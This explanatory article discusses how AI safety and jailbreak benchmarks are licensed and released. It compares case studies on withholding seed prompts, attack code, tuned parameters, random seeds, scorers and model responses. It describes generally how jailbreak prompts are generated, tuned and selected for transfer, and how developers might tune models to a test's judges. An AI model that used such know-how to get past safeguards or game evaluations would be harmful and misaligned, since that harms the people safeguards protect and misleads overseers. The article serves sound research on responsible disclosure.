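# Licensing and Gated Release of AI Safety Benchmarks

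## What a safety benchmark release contains, and who controls its use

An AI safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for how an AI model behaves when someone asks it for something harmful or tries to get past its safeguards. A typical benchmark sends the model hundreds or thousands of requests, such as for malware or help with a violent crime, and reports how often the model complied. Researchers publish benchmarks so that others can repeat the measurement, run it on newer models and look for mistakes in it. But an attacker can use the published files as a ready list of requests or tricks that have already worked. And if the test items end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model's score can rise without any improvement in its behavior.

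A team with a finished benchmark can publish everything, with the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and the data under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0. Both are permissive licences, which allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the notices or gives credit. The team can instead choose a gated release, in which some parts go only to people who ask, accept terms and, in some cases, pass a review.

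Two projects from 2026 are near opposite ends of the range from full to restricted release. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a browser benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, provides code under the permissive MIT licence, attack templates and records of the agents' runs under CC BY 4.0, configuration files, and a command-line tool that repeats every phase of the experiment. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chat models' safeguards weaken over several turns of conversation, leaves out the exact prompts that worked. The stated reason is that precise wording could give attackers uplift (help beyond what they already had) without a matching benefit to research. Anyone who wants the full material to replicate the study has to ask the author.

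### The parts of a release

A benchmark is a bundle of files that do different jobs, so whether to publish is better decided file by file. In many safety benchmarks, researchers write or collect plain harmful requests, and an attack method rewrites each one into a version that might get past a model's safeguards. Software sends the rewritten versions to the model, and a scorer, often another language model, judges the replies. The main result is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that the scorer judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour.

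| Part | What it is | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | Plain harmful requests, the raw material for attacked versions | See how a model handles the undisguised request, or try a new attack on the same requests |
| Attack code | The program that turns a seed prompt into an attacked version | Run the attack without rebuilding it from a description |
| Attack parameters | The attack's settings, such as its templates, search budget and tuned values | Run the attack at the strength that the paper reports |
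| Random seeds | The numbers that start the random generators | Repeat the same random choices |
| Finished attack prompts | The exact text that went to the model | Send identical text to another model |
| Harness | The software that sends test items, records responses and scores them | Test a new model under the same conditions |
| Scorer | The rule, program or judge model that decides whether a response counts as forbidden behaviour | Produce scores comparable with the published ones |
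| Model responses | What the tested models wrote back | Check whether the scorer judged correctly |
| Results | Verdicts, counts and attack success rates | Recompute the published statistics |

Not every benchmark has all nine parts. For example, a benchmark that sends only plain requests has no attack code or attack parameters. The scorer normally runs inside the harness, but a team can set different access rules for it. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence against people who strip the safety training out of downloadable models, comes with its harness and the structure of its judging, but only vetted researchers can get the full text of the scoring rubric.

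What someone can check depends on which of these parts they hold. With the public files from *Fool's Gold*, which include numeric verdicts and counts but no generated text, a reader can redo the arithmetic but has no way to tell whether any particular verdict was right. The paper is candid that the public code alone does not reproduce its restricted material. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which AI attackers and defenders face each other over several rounds, goes further and includes the saved transcripts. From those anyone can rebuild the paper's tables and figures offline, though running a fresh contest still requires access to the models. (Its release omits the attack and defence programs that outside participants wrote.)

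### Two meanings of "seed"

The word "seed" causes real confusion here, because two of the parts share it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Seed prompts are plain written requests that the researchers then transform into jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safeguards.

A random seed is the number from which a program starts making random choices, and the same program with the same seed makes the same choices again. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses seeds in the ordinary way. The researchers trained their base classifier four times, each with a different seed, and reported the average and the spread so that readers would not mistake one lucky run for a typical one. In some of their other training runs, the seed also set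 the starting point of a random disturbance added during training.

"We do not release our seeds" could therefore mean that a team is withholding harmful text or a number like 1234, so a release statement should say "seed prompts" or "random seeds" in full. The number is harmless by itself, but someone who also has the seed prompts, the attack code and the attack parameters can often regenerate the finished attack prompts. A team that publishes all four and withholds only the finished prompts may have withheld very little. Regeneration doesn't always work, because some attacks call a commercial model as they run, and that model may not give the same answer twice.

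### Licence and access

A licence is a rights holder's permission to copy, change and share a work on stated conditions. Access control is a separate restriction on who can get a copy.

A licence and an access gate can't substitute for each other. If a team releases a public download under a use-restricted licence, which forbids listed uses such as building malicious software, anyone can still fetch the file, including people who have no intention of reading the licence. If the team gates the file but gives it a permissive licence, the first person granted access may lawfully post it elsewhere, unless the terms of access forbid it.

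Teams can combine gated access with a licence. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) is a collection of 6,675 prompts that separates requests for malicious code from requests for security knowledge. Its repository is gated, and its licence (OpenRAIL++ with an added clause) prohibits using the data to train systems that generate malicious software. The gate lets the maintainers screen recipients, and the licence gives them terms to cite if a recipient misuses the data.

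They can also decide part by part, sometimes at very fine grain. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents through instructions planted in emails, web pages and code. From 8,648 successful attacks they selected 2,679 as a benchmark, and then treated the material like this:

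- Everyone gets the evaluation kit, minus the attack text.
- Everyone also gets 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, and that failed on every closed model.
- People who ask can have a model evaluated on the full benchmark, which is not the same as receiving the benchmark.
- Each participating AI company gets the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable ones.
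- Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, get the whole dataset.

*DACE* (2026) presents a method for training models against an attacker that keeps adapting. The team withholds the attacker model, publishes an archive of attacks with the operational details removed, and gives the full archive to people who sign a non-misuse agreement.

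A benchmark can be gated for reasons other than danger. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a testbed for coding agents that doesn't involve harmful requests. Its test worlds and answers are still released only on justified request, because answers that reach a training set would spoil the test for every later user. The generator's design is public, so other researchers can build new instances.

Restricting access to a benchmark also affects what others publish about it. Stanford AIMS Lab maintains a database of how individual models did on individual benchmark items, including 48 from h4rm3l, a system for composing jailbreak attacks. H4rm3l's makers restrict access to it, and the lab stores identifiers for those items instead of the question text. Visitors can see which of six models passed each item, but have to go to the original benchmark for the wording.

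### An early open release: MLCommons v0.5

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers known for its MLPerf speed tests, chose a nearly fully open release in 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) released all 43,090 test prompts, which cover seven categories of harm, along with the annotation guidelines, the taxonomy behind the categories and a testing tool called ModelBench. They licensed the software under Apache 2.0 and the other resources under CC-BY.

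They withheld only the model responses. They worried that a response might contain something directly usable (their example is a model that names hacker sites on the dark web), and that skilled attackers could study unsafe responses for ways to break the filters on existing products.

Vidgen and colleagues kept specialised terms out of the prompts so that they could publish them, and they accept that this made the prompts less effective as tests. The benchmark also contained no jailbreaks. It assumed a malicious user who knows little about AI and makes harmful requests directly. The team described v0.5 as a proof of concept that nobody should use to judge a real system, and it anonymised every model it tested. The release is therefore a good precedent for publishing mild prompts under permissive licences, but a weak one for publishing attacks that work.

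Even with such mild material, Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to be less open. Published test items can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to a test they have seen. The team weighed these risks against the loss of trust and shared learning that comes with a hidden test. The options they listed were to withhold a random portion of the prompts, withhold certain types of prompt, delay publication by about six months, and retire the dataset if its integrity came into doubt.

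MLCommons now divides the prompts of AILuminate, its current safety benchmark, into a public practice set and a private official set. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, templates and code of the jailbreak benchmark.

Version 0.5 also came with rules, separate from any licence or gate, for organisations that publish results for their own models. They must not train on the benchmark data, must retract results if the data turns out to have been in training, and must state which version of the test they used. MLCommons also discourages tricks that raise the score without improving safety, such as tuning a model to refuse exactly the topics in the test. It can enforce the rules by restricting the use of its trademarks, correcting the public record, and permanently banning a system. These measures may deter companies that want to advertise a result under the MLCommons name, but they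 could not stop anyone else from downloading the prompts and training on them.

### Thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts

For one part of the field, there is decent evidence of how teams choose release terms when no consortium sets the rules. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections of prompts that ask coding models to write malicious software. The reviewers searched preprint servers and publishers' libraries on 5 and 6 May 2026, then followed up the references in what they found. They included collections that targeted coding models or coding agents, were public or at least described in usable detail, and tested whether the model refuses to write malicious code. These criteria excluded general jailbreak sets, multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, and benchmarks that ask whether a model's ordinary code contains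 bugs. The reviewers found about 370 records and references, or roughly 150 after removing duplicates. They read 30 in full and kept twelve. They added the thirteenth, ASTRA, a few days later because its lead author emailed them about it.

| Licence that the reviewers found | Collections |
|---|---|
| MIT | AdvBench, CyberSecEval (code), JailbreakBench, CIRCLE, ASTRA |
| CC BY 4.0 | RedCode, CySecBench |
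| CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial use only) | MOCHA |
| None | RMCBench, MCGTest, MalwareBench, Scam2Prompt, JAWS-Bench |

Apache 2.0 does not appear in the list. These teams use the MIT license where MLCommons used Apache 2.0, and several apply the MIT license to data as well as code.

The five collections in the last row are an upper limit on the number without a licence, because Young and Moody looked mainly at each paper's preprint page and the dataset's own description page. They say that the code repositories would need a separate check. They note that MCGTest's repository does state terms, which they had not confirmed. They did look at the front page of MalwareBench's repository and found no licence there. Still, a user who has to search for a licence is in an awkward position, since without one it is unclear what reuse the law allows.

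The review's main finding on access is that none of the thirteen was gated at first release, but its own entry for MOCHA contradicts this. The entry describes MOCHA's test sets as a gated release on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and says the team shares the 10,084 training prompts only on request. Perhaps the team added the gating after the first release, but the review doesn't explain the conflict. A safer reading is that twelve of the thirteen were open and one was at least partly gated.

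The companion finding, that no collection had a takedown policy (a published route for getting content removed), looks more solid. In its comparison of how the collections are distributed, the review lists a public issue page on GitHub as the contact for six of them and no contact for the other seven. (For MOCHA it also gives an author's email address, but as the place to ask for the training data.)

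The sample is also biased, because a search for published prompt collections mostly finds teams that chose to publish and would miss a team that kept its prompts private and wrote little about them. The result doesn't carry over to safety benchmarks in general, either. Young and Moody screened h4rm3l, the access-restricted system in the Stanford database, but dropped it because it isn't specific to coding.

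The reviewers regard the lack of gates as a gap and recommend that teams consider gated access for collections whose prompts elicit working malware. The example they recommend following is a collection they had built themselves, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), whose prompt text goes only to researchers who apply. They disclose their connection to it. Their recommendation rests on their judgement that friction deters bulk copying by attackers, since they measured what teams did and not what happened to the prompts afterwards. They leave open how dangerous a collection should be before it needs a gate.

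## Deciding which parts to withhold

People can rebuild some parts of a benchmark from others, so a team needs to know which parts can be rebuilt from which before it decides whether to withhold each file.

### How a program makes the test items

Most jailbreak benchmarks generate their test items with a program. An attack method might put a seed prompt inside a fixed template, change its wording, or have another language model rewrite it repeatedly until a target model complies. The team usually tries several settings of each method on a few spare prompts and keeps the settings that work best. It then sets the random seed, runs the program over all the seed prompts, and discards garbled outputs, keeping the rest as the finished attack prompts.

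MalwareBench, one of the thirteen malicious-code collections in the previous section, shows how the numbers grow. As Young and Moody describe it, its makers wrote 320 requests for malicious code by hand and put each one through eleven jailbreak methods:

320 seed prompts × 11 transformations = 3,520 test items

Across 29 models, the transformations lowered the average refusal rate from 60.93% for the plain requests to 39.92%.

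Suppose a team with this design publishes the 320 requests and the program for the eleven methods, including the settings, but withholds the 3,520 finished prompts for safety. Anyone can run the program to regenerate those prompts, or close equivalents if the methods make random choices. The program is also more useful to an attacker than the finished prompts, because it can turn any new request into eleven attack prompts. Someone with a particular crime in mind probably cares more about a request for help with that crime than about the benchmark's 320.

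Publishing the finished prompts and withholding the program can also reveal the attack method. If the method wraps every request in the same template, the template appears 320 times with a different request inside it, and a reader can recover it by comparing a few examples. The prompts reveal less if a language model composes each attack individually.

### Code, parameters and random seed

A random seed matters only where the program leaves something to chance. Take an imaginary attack program with 50 templates that picks three at random for each seed prompt. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and the random seed settles which set each prompt gets. If the team hides that number, a developer who has everything else still doesn't know which test items the benchmark contains and can't train a model on those exact items. (The developer can still train on thousands of similar ones; the next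 section covers how much the protection is worth.)

Hiding the random seed helps protect against contamination but does almost nothing to prevent misuse. An attacker can enter any other number and get a different draw from the same 50 templates, which will work about as well on average.

The one exception is a random seed chosen by search. If the team tried a thousand seeds and kept the one whose prompts broke the most models, it should treat that seed like any other tuned setting.

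Hiding the random seed can also fail to stop others from reconstructing the test items. In a design like MalwareBench's, where every request is combined with every method, the seed may determine very little. Researchers also tend to pick seeds like 0 or 42, so someone who has the program and a single published test item could try small numbers until the output matched. A team that wants to hide its seed should draw it from a very large range.

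The table shows the main combinations. It assumes that the seed prompts are public.

| Attack code | Attack parameters | Random seed | What an attacker gains | What a replicator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Public | The exact test items, plus a tuned attack for any other request | Regenerate the same items and rerun the test |
| Public | Public | Withheld | A tuned attack for any request, but not the exact items | Generate a fresh set of the same kind and see whether the attack success rate is similar |
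| Public | Withheld | Either | A working program that still needs tuning | Run the attack at default or guessed settings, without knowing whether a lower rate means a failed replication or just worse settings |
| Withheld | Public | Either | Good settings for a program that they must first rebuild | Try to rebuild the program; even with the random seed, the items will differ unless the new program makes its random choices in the same order |
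| Withheld | Withheld | Either | Whatever the written description gives away | Recompute statistics from the published results, or ask the team for access |

The first row doesn't hold for attacks that call a commercial model as they run.

Short of withholding the code, withholding the parameters most reduces what an attacker gains. Good settings take work to find, and an attacker who receives them skips that work. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues read the original publication of each attack and listed its documented options. They set aside about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each kind of harm, and kept them out of the final test. They ran each attack on those prompts under a range of settings, sent the output to three models, and had both people and language models judge the replies. The benchmark uses the settings with the highest attack success rates.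 With 15 prompts and three models, each setting produces 45 replies to judge. The number of settings tried per attack isn't public, but trying ten, for illustration, for each of twelve attacks would produce 5,400 replies.

Still, publishing the parameters can save an attacker only a modest amount of work. The options that Maple and colleagues tried were already in print, so an attacker could repeat the search, and would need only one working attack, whereas a benchmark needs a dozen at full strength. Attacks also become less effective over time. The team sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and suggests two possible reasons: newer models may better resist attacks that are several years old, and papers define success differently. A team that thinks its parameters are too dangerous to publish should therefore first check that they still work on current models.

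### MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

The MLCommons benchmark measures how much worse a model behaves under attack than without one. Each system gets the 264 seed prompts as written and then attacked versions of the same prompts. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses to attacked prompts

Across eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team built twelve attacks and reports results for eleven. It left out the twelfth, from a category called Content Framing and Deception, because of a limitation in the automated scorer.

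Little of the raw material is new. MLCommons took the seed prompts from its own public practice set of about 12,000, and it took every attack from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. It then selected and tuned this material. For the seed prompts, it ran the practice set on twelve systems and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two of them. It ranked those by how many systems had responded safely and shortlisted the top 75 for each kind of harm. Two reviewers picked 24 from each shortlist, preferring short, direct requests that would survive rewriting. MLCommons describes this procedure publicly. It divides public from private material as follows.

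| Part | Public | Held back, for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | The practice set they come from and the selection procedure | Which seed prompt goes with which attack |
| Attacks | The taxonomy of attack types and general descriptions | The identity of the attacks used, their templates, code and settings |
| Finished attack prompts | None | All |
| Scorer | Its stages, the scoring rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation, and its measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions, the thresholds, and how it combines verdicts |
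| Responses and labels | None in full | Prompt and response records, human annotations, scoring records |
| Results | Each system's overall grade and Resilience Gap; results by kind of harm and by attack category, pooled across systems | Each system's results by kind of harm or attack category |

MLCommons keeps the complete evidence, including the material in the right-hand column, and says that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see it under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

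Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding material: people could misuse it, and developers could tune their systems to the test. Only the second applies to the scorer. Nobody could commit a crime by knowing which models judge the responses and with what instructions, but a developer could use that information to train its own system to score well with those judges.

An attacker can still get a hint from the public results about which attacks to try first. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks and several other categories. But this finding agrees with earlier published work, so it adds little to what an attacker could already have read.

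### The six criteria

MLCommons judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it, and not by the harm it would typically cause. For each kind of harm in the benchmark, the team considered:

- how severe the harm would be;
- how widely it would spread;
- whether anyone could reverse it;
- whether the content has a lawful purpose;
- whether attackers lack information, or lack something material;
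- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are.

The fifth question is probably the most useful for deciding what to withhold. One more page of text doesn't change much if the main obstacle to a crime is getting hold of some controlled material, but it could supply what an attacker lacks if the obstacle is know-how. The sixth is harder to apply, because Maple and colleagues don't say which answer favors withholding. A skilled attacker needs less help from a release but can do more with whatever help it gives.

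MLCommons scrutinised indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation most closely. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and causing them requires specialised knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish scores for individual systems in future versions, after child-safety experts advised it that these would help organisations that respond to this kind of abuse. It made this decision even though this is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, which would seem to argue for at least as much secrecy.

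A category's scores can have an important legitimate audience even when its prompts and model responses have none. A team that applies the six criteria to the whole category at once, and then withholds everything in it, would miss this.

The criteria come with no weights or thresholds, so they work better as a list of points to discuss and can't settle a disagreement between two careful teams. Elsewhere in the paper, Maple and colleagues add considerations about the weakness itself: whether an attack transfers between models, whether someone could use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch the weakness. All eight systems in the benchmark are models that anyone can download. If an attack on such a model becomes public, its developer can release a better version but can't fix the copies that people already have.

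### Publication as an irreversible step

MLCommons treated every disclosure decision as permanent because nobody can effectively withdraw a published result. A team that withholds a file can still publish it later.

Malicious-code prompts spread quickly once they are public. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* draws its 1,554 prompts entirely from earlier public collections, including MalwareBench, RMCBench and CySecBench. Young and Moody found that one part of JAWS-Bench reuses RMCBench's prompts and that JailbreakBench took some of its items from AdvBench. If the RMCBench repository were deleted, its prompts would survive in at least two other collections.

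Before publishing, MLCommons circulated preliminary results and its disclosure plan to its working groups and outside experts. Child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the plan for their category, and developers of the tested systems got 14 days' notice. The full process would be a lot for a small academic team to copy, but asking someone outside the project to review the release plan while it can still change takes little effort.

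### Withholding results because they are too uncertain

MLCommons restricts one item in the table of public and private material for a separate reason, measurement error. It won't publish how each system did on each kind of harm, even for mild categories like defamation. A member organisation proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition, which version 1.0 can't meet.

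Part of the trouble is that each category has only 24 seed prompts, so a single response moves a system's baseline rate by about 4 percentage points. If a system gave two unsafe responses out of 24, its measured rate would be 8%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 26%. Even the pooled figures rest on small counts. The baseline rate for violent crimes across eight systems, 1.56%, is three unsafe responses out of 192.

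The larger problem is the scorer. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The human labels are also limited: nine reviewers labelled a first batch of 40 responses, with high agreement on the final verdict, but only one person labelled each of the other 819.

Those error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A scorer that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would report an unsafe rate between those two figures on any set of responses, but the benchmark reports 18.65% under attack. The scorer must therefore flag a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than it did on the calibration set, perhaps because the benchmark contains more flat refusals, which are easy to judge. The published figures don't show how much smaller. Nobody outside MLCommons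 can use them to calculate a margin of error for a particular system. MLCommons says it can't do so either, because the scorer returns only yes or no, with no measure of confidence.

This seems a sound reason to wait. A wrong number about a named system could lead buyers to choose a worse one, or lead attackers to think a well-defended model is an easy target. But the reason is temporary, and MLCommons promises to release the detailed results, except those for the indiscriminate weapons category, once it can attach margins of error to them.

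### BioDisclose: the same files, sanitised and restricted

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical knowledge when someone disguises the request. It puts 24 scenarios into four framings, such as a scholarly document or a historical record, and words each framing in five ways, for a total of 480 prompts. MalwareBench multiplies its prompts in the same way, but the two benchmarks differ in which part is dangerous. In *BioDisclose*, the biological detail in the scenarios is sensitive, and the detail in the answers is even more so, whereas earlier jailbreak research had already described role-play and similar disguises.

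Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the material inside the files. Their appendix sets out a planned public release with sanitised descriptions of all 24 scenarios, and with templates in which placeholders stand in for restricted organisms, materials and quantities. It also includes the scoring rubric, the code for the scorer and the statistics, and aggregate results. The original high-risk prompts and the most detailed responses stay out of the public repository, and researchers may get them through controlled access. (The paper's ethics statement says that users must accept terms before they get the data, which leaves it unclear whether the sanitised part has conditions too.)

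They sort the model responses by how much each one gives away:

| Level of disclosure | Planned treatment |
|---|---|
| Refusal, or a safe redirection | Generally public after routine screening |
| General concepts only | Generally public after routine screening |
| Some technical detail | Public after redaction where needed |
| A complete workflow | Withheld from the public release |

Benchmark developers can release the labels separately from the text. Readers can then recompute the statistics without seeing the dangerous answers, but they would need the text to check whether the labels are right.

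This split protects the biology but not the disguises, since anyone can replace the placeholder with their own request. That's probably the right tradeoff here because the disguises are already familiar, but it would be a bad one for a benchmark built around a new and powerful attack.

Zhu and colleagues differ from MLCommons on two parts. They plan to publish the scorer's code, while MLCommons keeps its scorer's configuration private so that nobody can tune a system to it. They also print tables of each named system's results in each area of biology, which MLCommons' rule would keep private. In the laboratory-safety area, for example, the share of responses with detailed technical content ranged from 11.3% to 83.8% across five systems. Each of those figures rests on 80 prompts built from only four scenarios. The paper gives wide confidence intervals for the overall rates (3.1% to 16.7% for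 a system that scored 9.2%), but none in the tables for individual areas.

The published tables help a laboratory choose a model, but they also help an attacker decide which model to ask. The openness is easier to defend for Zhu and colleagues because they tested each system through its provider's own service, where the provider can tighten the safeguards after reading the paper. Providers can't do this for the downloadable models that MLCommons tested.

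### CSTM-Bench: public data, private generator

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) makes the finished test items public but withholds the program that generated them, the reverse of the choice described at the start of this section. The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, tests whether detectors notice an attack spread over many separate sessions with an AI agent, where no single message looks alarming. The program starts from a hand-written plan that divides each type of attack into stages. A language model then writes each session separately, and further steps pad the messages with ordinary work and mix in harmless sessions.

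The release has two versions of the same 54 scenarios, 26 with attacks and 28 without. For the second version, a language model reworded the sessions that a judge had flagged to make them look more innocent while keeping the technical substance of the attack. In 12 of the 26 attacks, the judge then flagged no individual session.

The dataset of 54 labelled scenarios is public under a permissive licence, but the generating code, the harness and the reference version of the paper's own detector component are not. Outsiders can run a detector on the scenarios and score it against the labels with the published formula, but they can't easily create more scenarios.

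This gives an attacker a fixed set of worked examples but no way to produce more. The arrangement would make sense for a team whose generator was the dangerous part, but Azarafrooz doesn't present it that way, and the paper's section on reproduction gives no reason for withholding the code. The motive may be commercial (Azarafrooz works at a security company) or just a matter of timing, so the paper is weak evidence that a careful team should do the same.

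The arrangement also works against Azarafrooz's own aims. He describes the benchmark as small, warns readers to treat its numbers as rough indications, and hopes that others will build larger ones, but they will have to reconstruct the pipeline from the description. Developers can also train on the 54 public scenarios, and only the person with the generator can readily produce new ones. EA-Graph avoids both problems by publishing its generator design and restricting access to its test worlds.

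### A part-by-part procedure

These cases suggest an order for the decisions. The early steps come first because their answers can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Find out what is already public. Search for the seed prompts, the attack methods and their settings, and count only what the release would add. An attack that has been in the literature for three years needs a different decision from one that the team invented last month.

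2. Locate the danger. In BioDisclose it lies in the biological detail and the answers, and in the MLCommons benchmark it lies mostly in the attacks. Protect that part first. Other parts may not need protection at all.

3. Try to rebuild the private parts from the public ones. Give a colleague who didn't work on the benchmark only the files marked for release and ask them to reconstruct the rest. If they can regenerate the attack prompts, the team has to withhold the code or the parameters as well, or else accept that the prompts are effectively public.

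4. Run the tuned attack on current models, including downloadable ones. If it works well on models that nobody can patch, withhold the parameters. If it works nearly as well at default settings, withhold the code too. If it has stopped working, there is much less reason to hide either.

5. Publish the random seed unless the exact test items need to stay out of training data. If they do, draw it from a large range and withhold it, but don't describe this as a safeguard against misuse. The team can publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that later proves which number it used.

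6. Sort the model responses by what they reveal. Refusals can usually go out after a check. Remove operational detail from partial answers, withhold complete ones, and publish the verdicts for all of them.

7. Publish the scoring rubric, the rules and the scorer's error rates in every case. Whether to publish the judge models and their instructions depends on who will use the benchmark. If companies will advertise their scores, they have a motive to tune their systems to the judge, and the team has a reason to keep its configuration private. A benchmark that only researchers use has less to fear.

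8. Publish results in as much detail as the margins of error support. For harms whose worst case is catastrophic, consider stopping at figures pooled across systems even when the measurements are good.

9. For anything still in doubt, go through MLCommons' six criteria with the worst realistic case in mind, and ask separately about the prompts, the responses and the scores. If the doubt remains, hold the part back and set a date to look at it again.

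10. State the reason for each withheld part in the release itself. A reader of the MLCommons paper knows that the detailed results are missing because of measurement error and can expect them later. A reader of the CSTM-Bench paper has no way to tell whether its generator is dangerous, commercially valuable or simply unfinished.

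## What withholding achieves against attackers and against training on the test

A team that withholds its attack prompts may be keeping them from two groups, attackers and developers who want a better score. Attackers need only one prompt that works on the model they are targeting. Developers already know how to build attacks, but they would gain a lot from knowing which items the benchmark contains. There is less reason to hide an attack from attackers if it was published years ago, but a developer could still train on the benchmark's exact version of it.

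People have argued a lot about misuse but measured very little of it. Contamination is easier to explain, but how much keeping benchmarks secret slows it remains an open question.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The argument about misuse is older than jailbreak benchmarks. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could build their own model, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

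*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether these arguments hold outside software. The paper compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

How much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the researchers publish. An original idea mainly helps capable people who had narrowly missed it, while code mainly helps less capable people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A finished jailbreak prompt is an extreme case because anyone who can copy and paste can use it.

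How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it can spread. For a software flaw, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

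Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before chatbot jailbreaks were commonly studied, so only the software column in this table follows their analysis. The other two columns apply their questions to jailbreaks.

| Question | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, if the method is in print | Often, if the method is in print |
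| Can an unskilled person use it? | Yes, with working exploit code | Yes, with the finished prompt | Yes, with the finished prompt and somewhere to run the model |
| Is there a complete fix? | Usually | Seldom; the developer can train against a known attack, but a variant may still work | Seldom, and only in the next version |
| Does the fix reach everyone? | Mostly, through updates | Yes, because the provider runs the only copy | No, because old copies stay in use |

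Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This applies less to jailbreaks, because a developer can retrain the model. By their criteria, attacks on hosted models seem closer to software flaws, and attacks on downloadable models closer to the master key. Their paper is theoretical, has no data on misuse, and leaves the wider benefits of open science out of the comparison.

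They reject the popular defence of publishing that a paper adds little to the existing literature or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, the field ends up publishing everything in small steps. They recommend that researchers choose the policy they'd want the whole field to follow. This conflicts with the advice in the previous section to count only what a release would add. That advice still seems right for an attack whose working code has been public for years, because one more team's silence wouldn't remove the code. The objection is stronger against benchmarks that collect scattered attacks, tune them and package them, because each new package makes the attacks a little easier to use.

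### Withholding attacks that are already in print

The best argument for withholding a selection of public attacks is that selecting attacks, like tuning them, takes work, and releasing the selection would save attackers that work.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, give a rough idea of how much selection adds. They ran four published attacks on four small downloadable models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. A random 500 of these prompts succeeded 53.1% of the time against ten other models, while the 500 that had broken the most of the four small models succeeded 81.8% of the time. Selection raised the success rate by almost 29 percentage points even though all the attack methods were already public.

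The same result shows that an attack can transfer to models it wasn't developed on, so a published list endangers systems that were never tested on the benchmark. It also shows that selection takes little equipment, so a skilled attacker could repeat the procedure with the same kind of small models. Withholding the selection therefore mostly hinders people who can't or won't run such a procedure themselves.

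Another argument for publishing is that defenders with less skill gain more from it. Large AI companies employ people who search for attacks, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect such companies to be the most likely to discover a weakness on their own. A small firm that wants to test its customer-service bot has no such staff, so it gains more from a public set of attacks. Secrecy can also hide poor work. StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, argues that simply counting successes overstates an attack's effectiveness when the model doesn't refuse but says nothing useful. Outsiders can catch that mistake only if they can see the responses. Some teams also have little that needs withholding. For example, the browser-agent benchmark described earlier argues that it gives attackers little help because its attacks failed.

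MLCommons' secrecy about its attacks probably helps against unskilled attackers, because they don't get a set of tuned prompts to paste. It helps less against skilled ones. Maple and colleagues use a public taxonomy that sorts jailbreaks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and they say the benchmark has attacks from every category, so a skilled reader could assemble a similar set.

They also point to downloaded models that nobody can patch. But someone who runs their own copy can remove its safety training (the problem that *Fool's Gold* addresses) and then doesn't need a jailbreak. The argument works better for attackers who can reach an old copy only through someone else's product, where they can type messages but can't alter the model.

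MLCommons has a reasonable case for withholding the finished prompts and tuned settings to prevent misuse, but a weak one for withholding the attacks' names. Withholding the names is more useful for keeping developers from tuning their systems to the test.

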